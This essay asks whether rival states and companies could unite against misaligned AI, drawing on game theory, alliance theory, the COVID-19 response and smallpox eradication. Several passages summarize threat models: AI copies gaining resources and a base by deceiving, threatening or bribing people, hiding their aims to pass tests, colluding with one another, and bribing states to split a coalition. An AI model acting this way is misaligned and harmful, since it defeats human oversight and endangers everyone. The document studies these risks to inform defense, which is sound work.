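# Humanity's division into rival states and companies as a barrier to joint defense against AI

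## Why it matters whether humanity can act as one party

Misaligned AI is artificial intelligence that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend and would not endorse. No organization acts for all of humanity, though writers on the dangers of misaligned AI often describe humanity as a single party that loses control, fights back or strikes a deal. The power to build, inspect, switch off or bargain with an advanced AI is divided among about two hundred states, the few frontier developers (the companies that build the most capable models of their time), and the people who work for them. These actors compete for money, influence and military advantage, and would continue to compete even if an AI threatened all of them. AI safety researchers borrow from game theory, the study of alliances and the philosophy of groups to study whether this division would cripple a common defense or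 might sometimes help it.

The worry about AI usually starts from a comparison with animals. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) suggest that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, might be as far ahead of us as we are of frogs or fieldmice. Holden Karnofsky warns on the blog Cold Takes that misaligned AI could run the world for its own ends, much as humans rather than other animals run it now. Frogs could not foresee human dominance or discuss it with one another.

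A common reply is that humans can foresee a threat, bargain with it and organize against it. On bargaining, Grace (2023) argues in *We don't trade with ants* that we don't trade with ants because we can't communicate with them, though people tend to assume it is because ants are weak and have nothing we could not simply take. Grace points out that ants could do plenty of work worth paying for, such as cleaning the insides of pipes or leaving a kitchen on request, and that a colony of a million might cost about $5 a day. An AI, by contrast, could communicate with us. Grace concedes that humans may at some point be less useful to AI than talking ants would be to humans, and adds that ants may also lack the memory and stable identity to keep a promise made five minutes ago.

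A person can keep a promise, and so can a company or a state, within limits, but humanity as a whole has no government, army or negotiator. International relations scholars call this anarchy, because no authority stands above states. Rendall and colleagues observe that superintelligence could end it if one state used a decisive lead to rule the rest, or if an AI escaped control and took the top position itself. Such an AI might offer humans the bargain that Grace imagines for ants, in which nobody gets hurt if they leave a place. No one could accept on behalf of eight billion people. If one person in a hundred took the offer as an insult and turned to sabotage, the AI would gain very little by making it.

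### What being one party would require

Christian List and Philip Pettit have given a fairly exact account of when a set of people counts as a single agent, and Pettit (2023) sets out the conditions in *Five elements of group agency*. The group must adapt how it pursues its goals to new circumstances. Its members must go along with the parts it assigns them. It also needs a voice that speaks for it with authority, which members generally have to construct through some procedure, since few groups let one person dictate. A group that meets these conditions can make commitments and honor them. In Pettit's view, corporations, churches, clubs and states all qualify. To qualify, humanity would need common aims, a way to make decisions and the power to bind its members.

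Shared aims differ in how much they settle. Pettit describes strangers on a beach who save a drowning child by forming a human chain into the water. They act together, but they are not an agent, because nothing about the group determines what it would do if the child were stuck on a crumbling cliff instead. Nearly everyone's wish to survive is a similarly limited shared aim. It doesn't settle how much risk to accept in exchange for faster medical research, for example, or how much to concede to an AI that asks for something.

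A group that decides each issue by majority vote can end up contradicting itself. Imagine three countries considering an AI's offer. Countries A and B believe that the AI would keep its word, but C does not. Countries B and C find the terms acceptable, but A does not. All three agree that they should accept only if the AI is honest and the terms are acceptable. A majority favors each condition, yet A and C form a majority against the offer. The case follows Pettit's example of three voters, and he reports that similar contradictions can arise under roughly any procedure that builds a group's view on each issue from its members' views on that issue. His remedy is to check every vote against earlier ones and reopen the question when they clash. Some member then has to give way, and if none will, the group cannot act as one. States that expect this check would also have a reason to misstate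 their beliefs.

On binding members, Pettit distinguishes reporting an intention from committing to it. A person who only reports an intention can later say that they misread their own mind or changed it. A group speaking through its authorized voice cannot use the first excuse, because those words determine its intention, and it can give up the second by making a pledge. The members need not be enthusiastic. A worker who takes a job to avoid starving still takes part in the firm, and a world body could likewise function with reluctant members if they did what it had promised. The UN Secretary-General can describe what the world wants but cannot order any state's army to stand down.

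Fighting as one party requires much less than signing a settlement as one. A coalition needs enough members, enough force and an enemy they agree on. The Allies won the Second World War without any power to sign for Sweden or Switzerland. A general settlement has to bind everyone, including those who never joined the coalition and those who lost the vote. Humanity might therefore manage a joint defense and still be unable to make peace, and an AI that wanted a general peace might find nobody able to agree to it for all of humanity. It could still make a separate deal with one state or one company, because each can sign for itself. The difference narrows where defense also needs everyone. Shutting down an AI in forty countries does not stop it if it can go on running in a forty-first.

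### Whether unity would be enough

In *AI Could Defeat All of Us Combined*, Karnofsky argues that AIs could defeat humanity even if everyone fought together. He sets aside why AIs would attack and asks what would happen if they did. His argument doesn't require superintelligence, only an AI that can do whatever a person working remotely can do. Training such a system takes far more computing power than running it, so on his estimate the computers that trained it could then run several hundred million copies for about a year. That is more than a hundred times the personnel of the US armed forces, and 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money, rent more hardware and look for ways to run more copies on it.

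The AIs would also need a place to operate that humans could not simply shut down. Karnofsky expects them to get one with human help, either from people they deceive, threaten or promise better treatment later, or from a government willing to make a deal. This fits awkwardly with his title, "AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined", since the AIs win partly because humans have not combined. Their task would be harder if nobody would provide a site, though Karnofsky thinks a large enough population of AIs would probably find a way.

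Some critics answer that a visible takeover would unite people. Unlike a civil war, in which many factions stand to gain from one outcome or another, an AI takeover would be bad for virtually everyone, so virtually everyone would have a reason to resist. Karnofsky also expects warning signs, but he doubts they would be clear enough in time. AIs waiting for an opportunity would mostly behave well, the incidents that occurred would look scattered, and the full purpose of even an AI-run base might be unclear. The two sides disagree less about whether people would unite against an open attack than about how long the attack would stay hidden and how strong the AIs would be by the time it became visible.

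Others think that having many AI owners protects humanity. Rival companies and governments will run AIs with different goals, and if one system tried to seize power, most of the others and their owners would defend the existing order because they have a stake in it. On this view, a united humanity with a single AI project might be in more danger than a divided one with many. Karnofsky answers that a balance among owners helps only while the AIs stay on their owners' sides. If AIs across the world shared aims that humans do not, or found it easier to deal with one another than with us, the balance that mattered would be between all the AIs and all the humans. Similar training methods might make AIs alike in this way, though competition among their makers might make their aims diverge.

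### Why members of a group fail to unite

A shared interest in a result does not give each member of a group a reason to work for it. In a collective action problem, all would gain if all contributed, but each does better by not contributing. Everyone in a shared flat wants a clean kitchen, for example, but each would rather leave the washing-up to the others. A flatmate who cooks there and never cleans is free-riding, which means enjoying a benefit that others provide. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* counts volunteering for military service against an external threat among the contributions that raise this problem. It also quotes David Hume's argument that cooperation is harder in large groups. Two neighbors can agree to drain a meadow because each sees that the project will collapse if he fails to do his part, but a thousand cannot, because each looks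 for an excuse to leave the work to the rest. Two governments, or a handful of frontier developers, are closer to Hume's two neighbors, while the whole membership of the United Nations is closer to his thousand.

With only two parties, much depends on which game they are playing. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), Bill and Rose each own a cap and would prefer the other's, but each does best by keeping their own and getting the other's too. In a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt, each side wants to cooperate if the other will, and defects only because it fears the other won't. For example, two friends may be willing to move a wardrobe together, but each will stay away if they expect to have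 to move it alone.

The two games can differ in just one number, the temptation *T*, which is a state's payoff from racing toward a dangerous AI while the other side holds back. In the table below, states A and B each choose whether to race or hold back, and each cell gives A's payoff and then B's.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, *T* |
| **A races** | *T*, 0 | 1, 1 |

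When *T*, the payoff for racing while the other side holds back, is 5, this is a prisoner's dilemma. If B holds back, A gets 5 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. A races either way, as does B, and each gets 1 when both could have had 3. When *T* is 2, A does better by holding back if B holds back, and by racing if B races. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are then both stable, and A's choice depends on what it expects B to do. If A thinks B will hold back with probability *q*, holding back earns A an average of 3*q* and racing earns 2*q* + (1 − *q*), which is 1 + *q*, so A should hold back if *q* is above one half. At *T* = 1 the threshold falls to one third, while at *T* = 5 A should race however likely B is to hold back.

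Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race to superintelligence belongs in the second category. The case for racing assumes that the winner would gain a decisive military advantage. But a system that powerful could also overwhelm the state that built it, so losing control would be catastrophic, which lowers the value of winning alone. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, reach a related result with a formal model. As states come to see losing control as more harmful, pausing can eventually become each state's best choice. Two states that both want to stop may still race because they fear each other. In an example from Katzke and Futerman, the United States sees a 10 percent chance of disaster if it builds superintelligence and a 20 percent chance that China will build it if the United States does not. If the United States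 regards a Chinese victory as no better than disaster, it builds.

Trust becomes much harder to sustain as the number of players grows if success requires all of them to cooperate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a lake that a single polluter can spoil. If each of the 193 members of the United Nations had a 99 percent chance of keeping an agreement, independently of the others, the chance that all of them kept it would be about 14 percent.

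A threatened state must also choose whose side to take. It can balance, which means joining with others against the strongest power, or bandwagon, which means joining the strongest power for safety or a share of its gains. The political scientist Stephen Walt holds that states usually balance, and that they do so against threats, which he measures by a rival's power, nearness, offensive capability and apparent aggressiveness. Schweller (1994), in *Bandwagoning for Profit*, objects that the two behaviors have different motives. States balance to avoid losses, but they usually bandwagon to gain something, which they may do even when nothing threatens them. An AI that showed hostility to everyone would give states Walt's reasons to unite. However, Walt expects very weak states to bandwagon, and every state might be very weak compared with a superintelligence. An AI that could offer one government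 help against its rival would appeal to the motive Schweller describes.

The 1930s offer evidence on whether a visible threat would bring people together. According to Schweller, Robert Kaufman cited the democracies' slow response to Hitler as evidence against Walt's theory that states ally against threats. Walt replied that Hitler's intentions were ambiguous before the Munich agreement of 1938 and that the response after March 1939 was vigorous. Even if Walt is right, the democracies responded vigorously only once Hitler's intentions were clear. A similar delay could do much more harm against an AI that can copy itself.

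Any alliance or bargain also has to hold once one side no longer needs it. A party has a commitment problem when it cannot make a believable promise because it will later have both the power and the motive to break it. For example, a seller who is paid for a car before handing over the title could keep both the money and the title. In the table, suppose A moves first and visibly holds back. If *T* is 2, B also holds back because 3 is more than 2, and A can safely go first. If *T* is 5, B races, and A, foreseeing this, does not hold back. Political scientists who explain war as a failure of bargaining treat this problem as central. It is especially severe for an AI that expects to grow stronger, since the humans who accept its promise today would have less and less power to enforce it.

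## How states responded to COVID-19

COVID-19 threatened every state at once. *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination* (Watson, Barnsley and colleagues, 2022) estimates that it had killed about 18 million people outside China by December 2021. No government wanted the virus to spread, and none was tempted to bandwagon, because siding with the virus offered no advantage. The pandemic therefore shows how well governments share warnings, supplies and medicines when the main obstacles are their separate interests and their hesitation.

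### The first weeks

When COVID-19 emerged, the International Health Regulations, which bind the members of the World Health Organization (WHO), already required governments to assess an urgent health event within 48 hours and report a potential international emergency to the WHO within 24 hours of that assessment. The WHO has no power to enforce these rules. *COVID-19* (2021), an official review of the response by the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, describes how the WHO learned of the outbreak in the Chinese city of Wuhan from sources other than such a report. On 30 December 2019, Wuhan's health commission sent two urgent notices to hospitals, and a business publication reported one of them the next morning. Taiwan's disease control agency then wrote to the WHO, a public monitoring service posted a translation of the article, and the WHO's office in China noticed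 a public bulletin from Wuhan. The WHO alerted every government on 5 January 2020.

Other countries needed the virus's genome to make tests and start on vaccines. The Wuhan Institute of Virology had sequenced it by 2 January, but the National Health Commission in Beijing had forbidden laboratories to publish anything about the virus without permission. A team under Zhang Yongzhen in Shanghai finished its own sequence on 5 January and reported it to the commission. The South China Morning Post reported in *Chinese laboratory that first shared coronavirus genome with world ordered to close* that Zhang's team published on 11 January because it saw no obvious move to warn the public. The government laboratories released their sequences a day later. Within a week several Chinese companies had test kits.

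Shanghai's health officials ordered Zhang's laboratory to close for "rectification" on 12 January and gave no reason. *Toxic*, a later Associated Press investigation, dates a closure to as early as 6 January and attributes it to officials in Beijing. *China delayed releasing coronavirus information for days at start of outbreak*, an earlier Associated Press investigation (2020), blames the delay in releasing the genome on tight control of information and on competition within China's public health system. China fell short of Pettit's standard for a group agent here, because one of its laboratories refused the role that Beijing had given it. The rest of the world gained from that refusal, since a government with complete control of its scientists would probably have released the genome later.

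The WHO praised China's openness all through January, but recordings obtained by the Associated Press show that WHO officials complained in private. Gauden Galea, the WHO's head in China, told one meeting that Beijing was passing on information 15 minutes before state television broadcast it. The reporters think the WHO praised China mostly to coax out more details, since it could not compel China to share any. In mid-January China's leaders privately concluded that a pandemic was likely. They warned the public six days later, on 20 January, according to the Associated Press's *China didn't warn public of likely coronavirus pandemic for 6 key days* (2020). The outbreak grew by a factor of 100 to 200 between 2 January and 30 January, when the WHO declared a global emergency.

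Most governments did little until March 2020, and secrecy cannot explain the delay. On 30 January, when there were only 98 known cases outside China, in 18 countries, the WHO declared a public health emergency of international concern, its highest level of alert. By March, it had counted 118,000 cases in 114 countries. The Independent Panel calls February 2020 a lost month and gives two reasons for it. Governments did not grasp the threat or know how to respond, and while the consequences were uncertain, waiting seemed to have fewer downsides than acting.

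Some governments acted early without any global agreement. The panel compared 28 countries and found that those that tried to stop every chain of infection, including New Zealand, South Korea, Singapore, Thailand and Vietnam, fared much better than those that waited. Many in east and southeast Asia had rebuilt their health agencies after the SARS epidemic of 2003. They also learned from Wuhan, whose lockdown had shown that strict measures could stop the virus. Separate states could try several responses at once and copy the ones that worked, although most copied them too late.

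### Masks and medicines

By March 2020 the world could make about 40 percent less protective equipment than it needed. Governments responded by keeping their supplies at home. Evenett (2020), a trade economist, counted 54 governments that had restricted exports of medical supplies by 21 March. A month later the World Trade Organization's *Export Prohibitions and Restrictions* (2020) reported that 80 countries and customs territories had restricted exports, including some that had restricted food or toilet paper. One of the 80 was the European Union, from which the Central African Republic had been buying all its protective spectacles and visors and 70 percent of its gloves.

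Trade law did little to stop export bans. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade prohibits them but exempts temporary ones that relieve a critical shortage, and in a pandemic nearly every medical product is in critical shortage. Members are supposed to tell the WTO about new restrictions, but by late April only 13 had done so, counting the EU as one. Hospital buyers in importing countries often could not find out which suppliers were still allowed to sell to them.

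For a single government in the spring of 2020, an export ban looked like the better choice whatever others did. If its neighbors kept selling masks, it could buy theirs and keep its own, and if they stopped, it needed its own even more. In the short run, this was a prisoner's dilemma. Over time, according to the WTO, low prices at home discourage production and encourage smuggling, and one country's ban can set off others. A government that considers these later effects has less to gain from a ban and may hold back if it expects its partners to do the same. In *Export Curbs on Essential Goods in the Wake of COVID-19* (2021), a briefing for the German development institute IDOS, Evenett writes that, to the best of his knowledge, Australia, Canada and Japan did not stop their manufacturers from filling foreign orders.

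Governments also made it easier to import medical goods and medicines. Global Trade Alert (2020), the monitoring project that Evenett leads, counted 240 such reforms in 106 nations in the first ten months of 2020. These reforms helped, but they are weak evidence of solidarity, because a country that lowers its own import barriers gets more supplies for itself. Letting scarce goods leave the country would be stronger evidence, but the number of medical export restrictions in force peaked at 147 in April 2020, and 110 remained in the autumn, 68 of them without an end date.

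Poorer countries did better when they bought together. The African Union set up a joint purchasing platform to keep richer buyers from shutting its members out. A supply system run by the United Nations and the WHO eventually delivered half of the essential supplies that reached low- and middle-income countries.

### Who got the vaccines first

Rich states began buying vaccines before anyone knew which would work. In an advance purchase, a government pays a company for doses of a vaccine that may fail its trials. The company can then build its factories early, and the government gets a place near the front of the queue. By November 2020, a single US agency had put $14 billion into COVID-19 research, manufacturing and purchases. This spending brought vaccines sooner for everyone, but it also determined who got the first doses.

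COVAX was a joint scheme to buy vaccines and divide them fairly among countries. It aimed to cover 20 percent of the population by the end of 2021 in the poorer countries whose doses donors paid for, and the WHO set a further target of 40 percent in every country by the same date. COVAX had planned to ship two billion doses in 2021 but did not ship its billionth until January 2022. Watson and colleagues attribute the shortfall to countries that had taken a larger share of the world's supply, manufacturers that broke their contracts with COVAX, and doses that arrived unpredictably, some of them close to expiry. Hesitancy also held down uptake in many countries. By 8 December 2021, about 69 percent of people in high-income countries were fully vaccinated, compared with under 4 percent in low-income countries.

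A rich state could give money to COVAX, the international vaccine-sharing scheme, and still outbid it for doses. Each private deal left fewer doses for the scheme that the same governments had endorsed. The effect was similar to free-riding, although these states did pay a share.

COVAX also relied heavily on India, where the Serum Institute was to make a large part of its early supply. When a wave of infections overwhelmed Indian hospitals in the spring of 2021, India stopped exporting vaccines. That August, a senior government adviser said exports would not resume until 2022, according to the trade publication Pharmaceutical Technology, though some restarted in late 2021. Few governments would have kept exporting with their own hospitals full. COVAX had a commitment problem with its main supplier, because the promise to export was least believable in the kind of emergency it was made for.

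### What fairer distribution would have changed

Watson and colleagues estimated how many deaths vaccines prevented by modeling the spread of the virus in 185 countries and territories. They fitted the model to the deaths in each country, ran it again without vaccines, and counted the difference. They estimated that vaccines prevented 14.4 million deaths in the year from 8 December 2020 based on official counts, or 19.8 million based on excess deaths, which are deaths above the number expected in a normal year. The second estimate is 63 percent of the deaths that would otherwise have occurred. Both estimates assume that people without vaccines would have mixed as freely as people did with them. They would probably have been more careful, so the true number of deaths prevented may well be lower.

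Forty-one countries fell short of COVAX's 20 percent target, and the same model estimates that reaching it would have prevented another 156,900 deaths. About half of those were in low-income countries, where vaccines prevented 180,300 deaths and would have prevented 45 percent more. If every country had reached the WHO's 40 percent target, vaccines would have saved another 599,300 lives, and the number saved in low-income countries would have more than doubled. Even those 599,300 lives equal only 3 percent of all the deaths prevented worldwide. The estimate also assumes extra doses, with none taken from other countries, so it measures the harm done by scarcity and not the effect of dividing the same supply differently.

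*Retrospectively modeling the effects of increased global vaccine sharing* (Moore, Hill and colleagues, 2022) estimates how many COVID-19 deaths 152 countries could have prevented in 2021 by sharing the same supply of vaccines differently. In its most generous scenario, countries pool all their vaccines from the start of the year and divide them by how many people in each country are still unvaccinated. This would have prevented 1.3 million deaths by the end of the year, or about 13 percent. Deaths would have fallen by 39 percent in low-income countries but risen by 22 percent in high-income ones, where the model assumes people return to normal life on the same dates with fewer of them protected. Waiting to share until everyone over 40 at home had two doses would have helped much less, because by then the virus had already spread widely through many poorer countries.

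If the donor countries ease their restrictions more slowly, the modeled worldwide death rate by the end of 2021 falls to 84 per 100,000 people, compared with 133 under the actual distribution. Some of that gain depends on the model's assumption that the arrival of new variants is tied to the total number of past infections. In the model, the more contagious Delta variant does not appear until about 35 percent of people have caught the virus, but real variants are less predictable.

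Moore and colleagues conclude that distributing vaccines by need benefits all countries. Their results support this only if rich countries accept longer restrictions or look far enough ahead to value slowing the emergence of new variants. A health minister in a rich country who looked only at 2021 would have seen that sharing meant more deaths at home in exchange for fewer abroad. Han, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *How enlightened self-interest guided global vaccine sharing benefits all*, address this problem with a model that includes travel between countries, and look for an incentive that would make sharing worthwhile for the countries that have the doses. This is more promising than appealing to a common interest that voters would not have felt for a year or more.

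### Where cooperation and competition worked

Scientists cooperated far better than trade ministries did. Zhang's genome sequence of the virus was posted on websites open to anyone. As early as 20 January 2020, the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, a nonprofit that funds vaccines against epidemic diseases, was seeking out and sponsoring vaccine candidates from Moderna and Oxford University. The world then had fewer than 600 known cases, and the WHO would not declare an emergency for another ten days. The coalition could move so fast because governments and foundations had set it up in 2017, after an Ebola epidemic, and because the WHO had meanwhile got researchers to agree on basic rules for sharing data and running trials in a crisis.

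Drug trials worked in much the same way. In April 2020 the WHO launched Solidarity, a large and deliberately simple trial that hospitals in many countries could join. By June, Britain's Recovery trial had shown that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, was effective and that hydroxychloroquine, which several politicians had promoted, was not. Doctors everywhere could use both results immediately. Unlike a mask, which only one person can wear, this kind of knowledge is a global public good. It reaches every country, whether or not that country paid for it, and one country's use leaves no less for the others. How much the giver lost by sharing explains much of the contrast between the open laboratories and closed borders of 2020. But companies guarded knowledge that had commercial value, and Watson and colleagues want faster sharing of vaccine patents and manufacturing methods next time.

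In April 2020 public health experts thought it optimistic to expect a vaccine within 12 to 18 months. The first dose outside a trial was given on 8 December, 11 months after Zhang published the genome. A year later 56 percent of the world's population had received at least one dose. Decades of research on HIV, Ebola and cancer vaccines made such rapid development possible, and regulators in the United States, Europe, India and Canada adopted emergency procedures to speed up trials.

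Companies and governments were also racing one another to develop vaccines, which helped. Discovering a vaccine is a best-shot good, one whose level depends on the largest single contribution, so the world needed only some of the many attempts to succeed. Suppose ten candidates each have a 20 percent chance of working, independently of the others. The chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.8<sup>10</sup>, or about 89 percent, compared with 20 percent for a single candidate. A failed vaccine cost its backers money but left everyone else no worse off, because companies tested each one on volunteers and had to convince a regulator before the public received it.

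The same arithmetic counts against racing if one failure can harm everyone. Suppose ten developers each have an independent 5 percent chance of losing control of a dangerous AI. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or about 40 percent, and each new competitor raises it. Vaccine makers had a strong reason to be first, but they could not win by skipping the tests, and a finished vaccine could do no harm while it sat in a freezer awaiting approval. An AI developer can use a new model internally before anyone outside the company has examined it, and a misaligned model might do its damage there. A race to build AI would be much closer to the vaccine race if every model had to pass an equally demanding test before anyone used it, and if the test could be trusted.

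### The Pandemic Agreement and the WHO since 2025

After the pandemic, governments tried to settle in advance who would share what in the next one. On 20 May 2025 the World Health Assembly, where the WHO's member states vote, adopted a legally binding Pandemic Agreement. It left the hardest part to an annex, which states must also adopt before they can sign the agreement. Under the annex, countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens and in return get access to the vaccines, tests and drugs that companies made from them.

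The annex was still unfinished in December 2026. In May the Assembly gave negotiators another year. By July they had two rival designs, one from a group of African states and one from the European Union. *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) compares them. Both would use binding contracts and a network of laboratories coordinated by the WHO. They differ over where samples and data should be kept, on what terms others may use them, and when a company that uses them owes something back. In September delegates were still working on what counts as a pathogen with pandemic potential. Several said there was no reason to rush, according to *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026). But one of the agreement's original architects warned against further delay in *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum* (Health Policy Watch,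 2026). Members now aim to put the text to the Assembly in May 2027, according to *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (WHO, 2026).

India's export halt helps to explain why the contracts matter so much. A country that hands over a virus sample gives up its bargaining power immediately, but the vaccines it gets in exchange come months later, when the states that make them have the strongest reason to keep them. By December 2025, more than 80 states, many of them African, had submitted draft contracts of their own. A contract that binds a manufacturer before an outbreak can make the promise of vaccines more believable, though a government can still block the shipment by banning exports.

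The United States left the WHO in January 2026, a year after President Trump ordered the withdrawal. US officials argued that the WHO had ignored Taiwan's early warning, although the Independent Panel's chronology shows that the WHO asked for more information the day after Taiwan's message. The WHO has cut its basic budget for 2026 and 2027 by 21 percent, to $4.2 billion, according to 林's *美正式撤出WHO引爆預算崩盤 北京高調喊捐5億美元恐淪空頭支票* (2026), a report for the Taiwanese news site Newtalk. China promised an extra $500 million over five years, but 17 months later there was no public record of any payment. China now owes the largest membership fee, but its voluntary donations stayed low in 2025, according to The Star's *Can China fill funding and leadership gaps after America quit the WHO?* (2026). A country outside the WHO still benefits when the organization detects an outbreak early, so both the American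 exit and the low Chinese donations leave others to pay for work that protects everyone.

In autumn 2026 the United States also blocked a UN declaration on preparing for pandemics. The director of the US disease control agency objected to "divisive ideologies" and the terms on pathogen sharing and drug patents, according to the World Socialist Web Site's *United States blocks UN pandemic preparedness declaration* (2026), a partisan source hostile to the US government.

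### How far the comparison with AI holds

States that fought over masks during the COVID-19 pandemic might still unite against a misaligned AI. COVID-19 killed a small fraction of the people it infected, and a rich country could protect most of its citizens without protecting anyone else's. A government that banned exports in 2020 was not risking its own survival. If an AI threatened every government's survival, states would gain much less by acting alone and might cooperate more than they did in the pandemic.

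States would have to believe AI is a threat before they joined in a defense against it, and that looks harder than it was with COVID-19. Nobody profited from the virus itself, yet in February 2020 waiting still seemed easier than acting to most governments. AI earns money for companies and may give states military advantages, so restraint would mean giving up some of those benefits from the first day.

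The virus was also easier to test for than an AI's aims might be. Once laboratories had the genome, they could test for the virus anywhere, and testing did not change how it behaved. Governments in 2020 disagreed about how dangerous it was, but they could count the deaths. An AI that hid its aims while it waited to act, as Karnofsky fears, might pass every test.

India halted its exports for the sake of its own patients, and negotiators on the pandemic annex have spent years failing to agree on terms, even with no outside party trying to divide them. An AI, unlike a virus, could offer bribes, and members of a coalition that already lacked trust would have to wonder which of them had accepted.

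A common defense would in some ways be easier against AI than against the virus. To slow the virus, governments had to change the daily habits of billions of people. The most capable AI models come from a few developers, who train them on huge numbers of specialized chips in data centers that are hard to hide. A handful of governments could inspect or switch off most of that hardware. They could also agree on limits before a dangerous system existed, which nobody had the chance to do with the virus.

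This advantage is greatest at the start. It shrinks as chips become cheaper and as companies release open-weight models, which they cannot recall because anyone can download the trained parameters. Concentration also means that very few people would see the first signs of trouble. Like Beijing in early January 2020, a developer that found them would have information the rest of the world needed and reasons to withhold it. Other countries might again depend on someone like Zhang to publish it.

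## How every country was brought into smallpox eradication

A single successful vaccine against COVID-19 could help every country, whoever developed it. Eradicating a virus is harder because it can spread again from any country where it survives. Smallpox was the first disease people deliberately wiped out worldwide. They did it during the Cold War, and the last infected countries included some with civil wars and hardly any roads.

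### How contributions add up

Economists used to assume that the amount of a public good is the sum of what a group's members contribute. In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer added the best-shot rule, which fits the discovery of a vaccine, and the weakest-link rule, under which the smallest contribution sets the level everyone gets. The economist Scott Barrett classifies problems between states in a similar way in *Why Cooperate?*, and AI Impacts (2016) reproduces the classification. In the table below, *x*<sub>1</sub> to *x*<sub>n</sub> are the contributions of *n* members, and the last column gives one of Barrett's examples.

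| Kind of good | Amount that everyone gets | Result if four members contribute 7, 7, 7 and 1 | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summation | *x*<sub>1</sub> + *x*<sub>2</sub> + … + *x*<sub>n</sub> | 22 | Limiting climate change |
| Weakest-link | min(*x*<sub>1</sub>, *x*<sub>2</sub>, …, *x*<sub>n</sub>) | 1 | Eradicating a disease |
| Best-shot | max(*x*<sub>1</sub>, *x*<sub>2</sub>, …, *x*<sub>n</sub>) | 7 | Defending against an asteroid |

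Barrett adds two categories. Mutual restraint covers goods that exist only while states refrain from an action, such as using nuclear weapons. Coordination covers common standards, such as those for measuring time.

Hirshleifer's example of a weakest-link good is a low-lying island called Anarchia. Each landowner builds a dike along their own stretch of coast, and the sea floods the whole island once it rises above the lowest dike. An owner who builds too low cannot rely on the neighbors' higher dikes, because the water floods that owner's land too. Hirshleifer therefore expected less free-riding than with other public goods. He thought this helped explain why people behave so unselfishly in disasters, when a community's survival may depend on each person doing their duty.

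*An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) supports this with experiments in which people free-rode least on weakest-link goods and most on best-shot goods. But the players chose one after another, which makes cooperation easier. Varian explains why in *System Reliability and Free Riding*. If the second owner can see the first owner's dike, the first can safely build as high as both find worthwhile, because the second will match it. If they build at the same time, every shared height from zero up to that maximum is stable, since neither gains by building higher than the other.

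In Varian's model, the maximum height of the dike depends on the owner with the least to gain relative to the cost of building. When owners' costs differ, a larger group tends to end up with a lower dike because it is more likely to include someone who finds building very expensive.

Brooks, in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*, objects that the owners on Anarchia don't really depend on one another. Suppose two people divide a square island down the middle, so that each has a coastline as long as two sides of the square. One of them could stay dry whatever the neighbor did by building dikes along both that coast and the shared boundary, a total of three sides instead of two. If the neighbor then enclosed the other half, they would have built five sides between them, when a joint dike needed only four. Rich countries protected themselves from smallpox in much the same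 way before eradication, at considerable expense.

### How doubt alone can cause failure

The classic test of what people do when they choose at the same time comes from van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*. Students at Texas A&M University each chose a whole number from 1 to 7, which stood for effort, without talking to one another. Crawford (1991), in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil's Experimental Results*, sets out the rule for what each player earned in a round:

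Payoff = $0.60 + $0.20 × (lowest number in the group) − $0.10 × (player's own number)

Each player earned $1.30 if everyone chose 7 and $0.70 if everyone chose 1. A player who chose 7 when someone else chose 1 got only $0.10. After each round the experimenters announced the lowest number and the group played again.

In groups of 14 to 16, the first choices varied widely but fell fast, and within ten rounds 72 percent of players were choosing 1. The experimenters then removed the cost of choosing a high number, and 84 percent of players chose 7 immediately. When the experimenters restored the cost, high numbers became risky again and 84 percent of players were choosing 1 within five rounds, even though they evidently understood the game and had just had a run of high numbers.

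Pairs did much better if they stayed together, and 90 percent of players in fixed pairs reached 7 within seven rounds. When players changed partners every round, their choices showed no clear trend.

Nobody in the large groups could free-ride. A player who chose 1 earned $0.70 whatever the others did, and gave up any chance of $1.30. The only reason to choose 1 was to guard against someone else's low number. If 1 and 7 were the only choices, a player should choose 7 only if the chance that everyone else will do so is above one half. In a pair, the other player must be more than 50 percent likely to choose 7. In a group of 15 whose members choose independently, each of the other 14 must be more than 95 percent likely to do so. A weakest-link effort is therefore a trust dilemma, and it can fail because members doubt each other, even if none of them wants to free-ride.

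According to Fatas, Neugebauer and Perote (2004), van Huyck and colleagues concluded from seven large groups that the best outcome was extremely unlikely. Devetag and Ortmann's *When and Why?* (2006) reviewed later experiments and came close to the opposite conclusion, that failing to reach it is probably the exception. Other researchers had reproduced the original failure several times but had also found many ways to prevent it. Groups did better if players could talk beforehand or try out high numbers over many rounds while risking little, or if the group started small and added members who knew its record. Governments can usually do these things, so the original experiment is probably too pessimistic a guide to diplomacy. It is a better guide when governments have to decide quickly and cannot see what the others are doing.

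The 2012 economics blog post *Flooding and the weak link game* suggests that a government may need to build flood defenses even where every landowner would gain from building their own. The closest equivalent to such a government in smallpox eradication was the WHO, which could only persuade countries to take part.

### From the Soviet proposal to the last case

By the 1950s the industrialized countries had stopped smallpox from circulating at home, but travelers kept bringing it back. The WHO's first director-general proposed a global eradication program in 1953, but the World Health Assembly rejected it as unrealistic two years later. The Soviet Union took no part in that debate because it did not actively participate in the WHO between 1948 and 1957.

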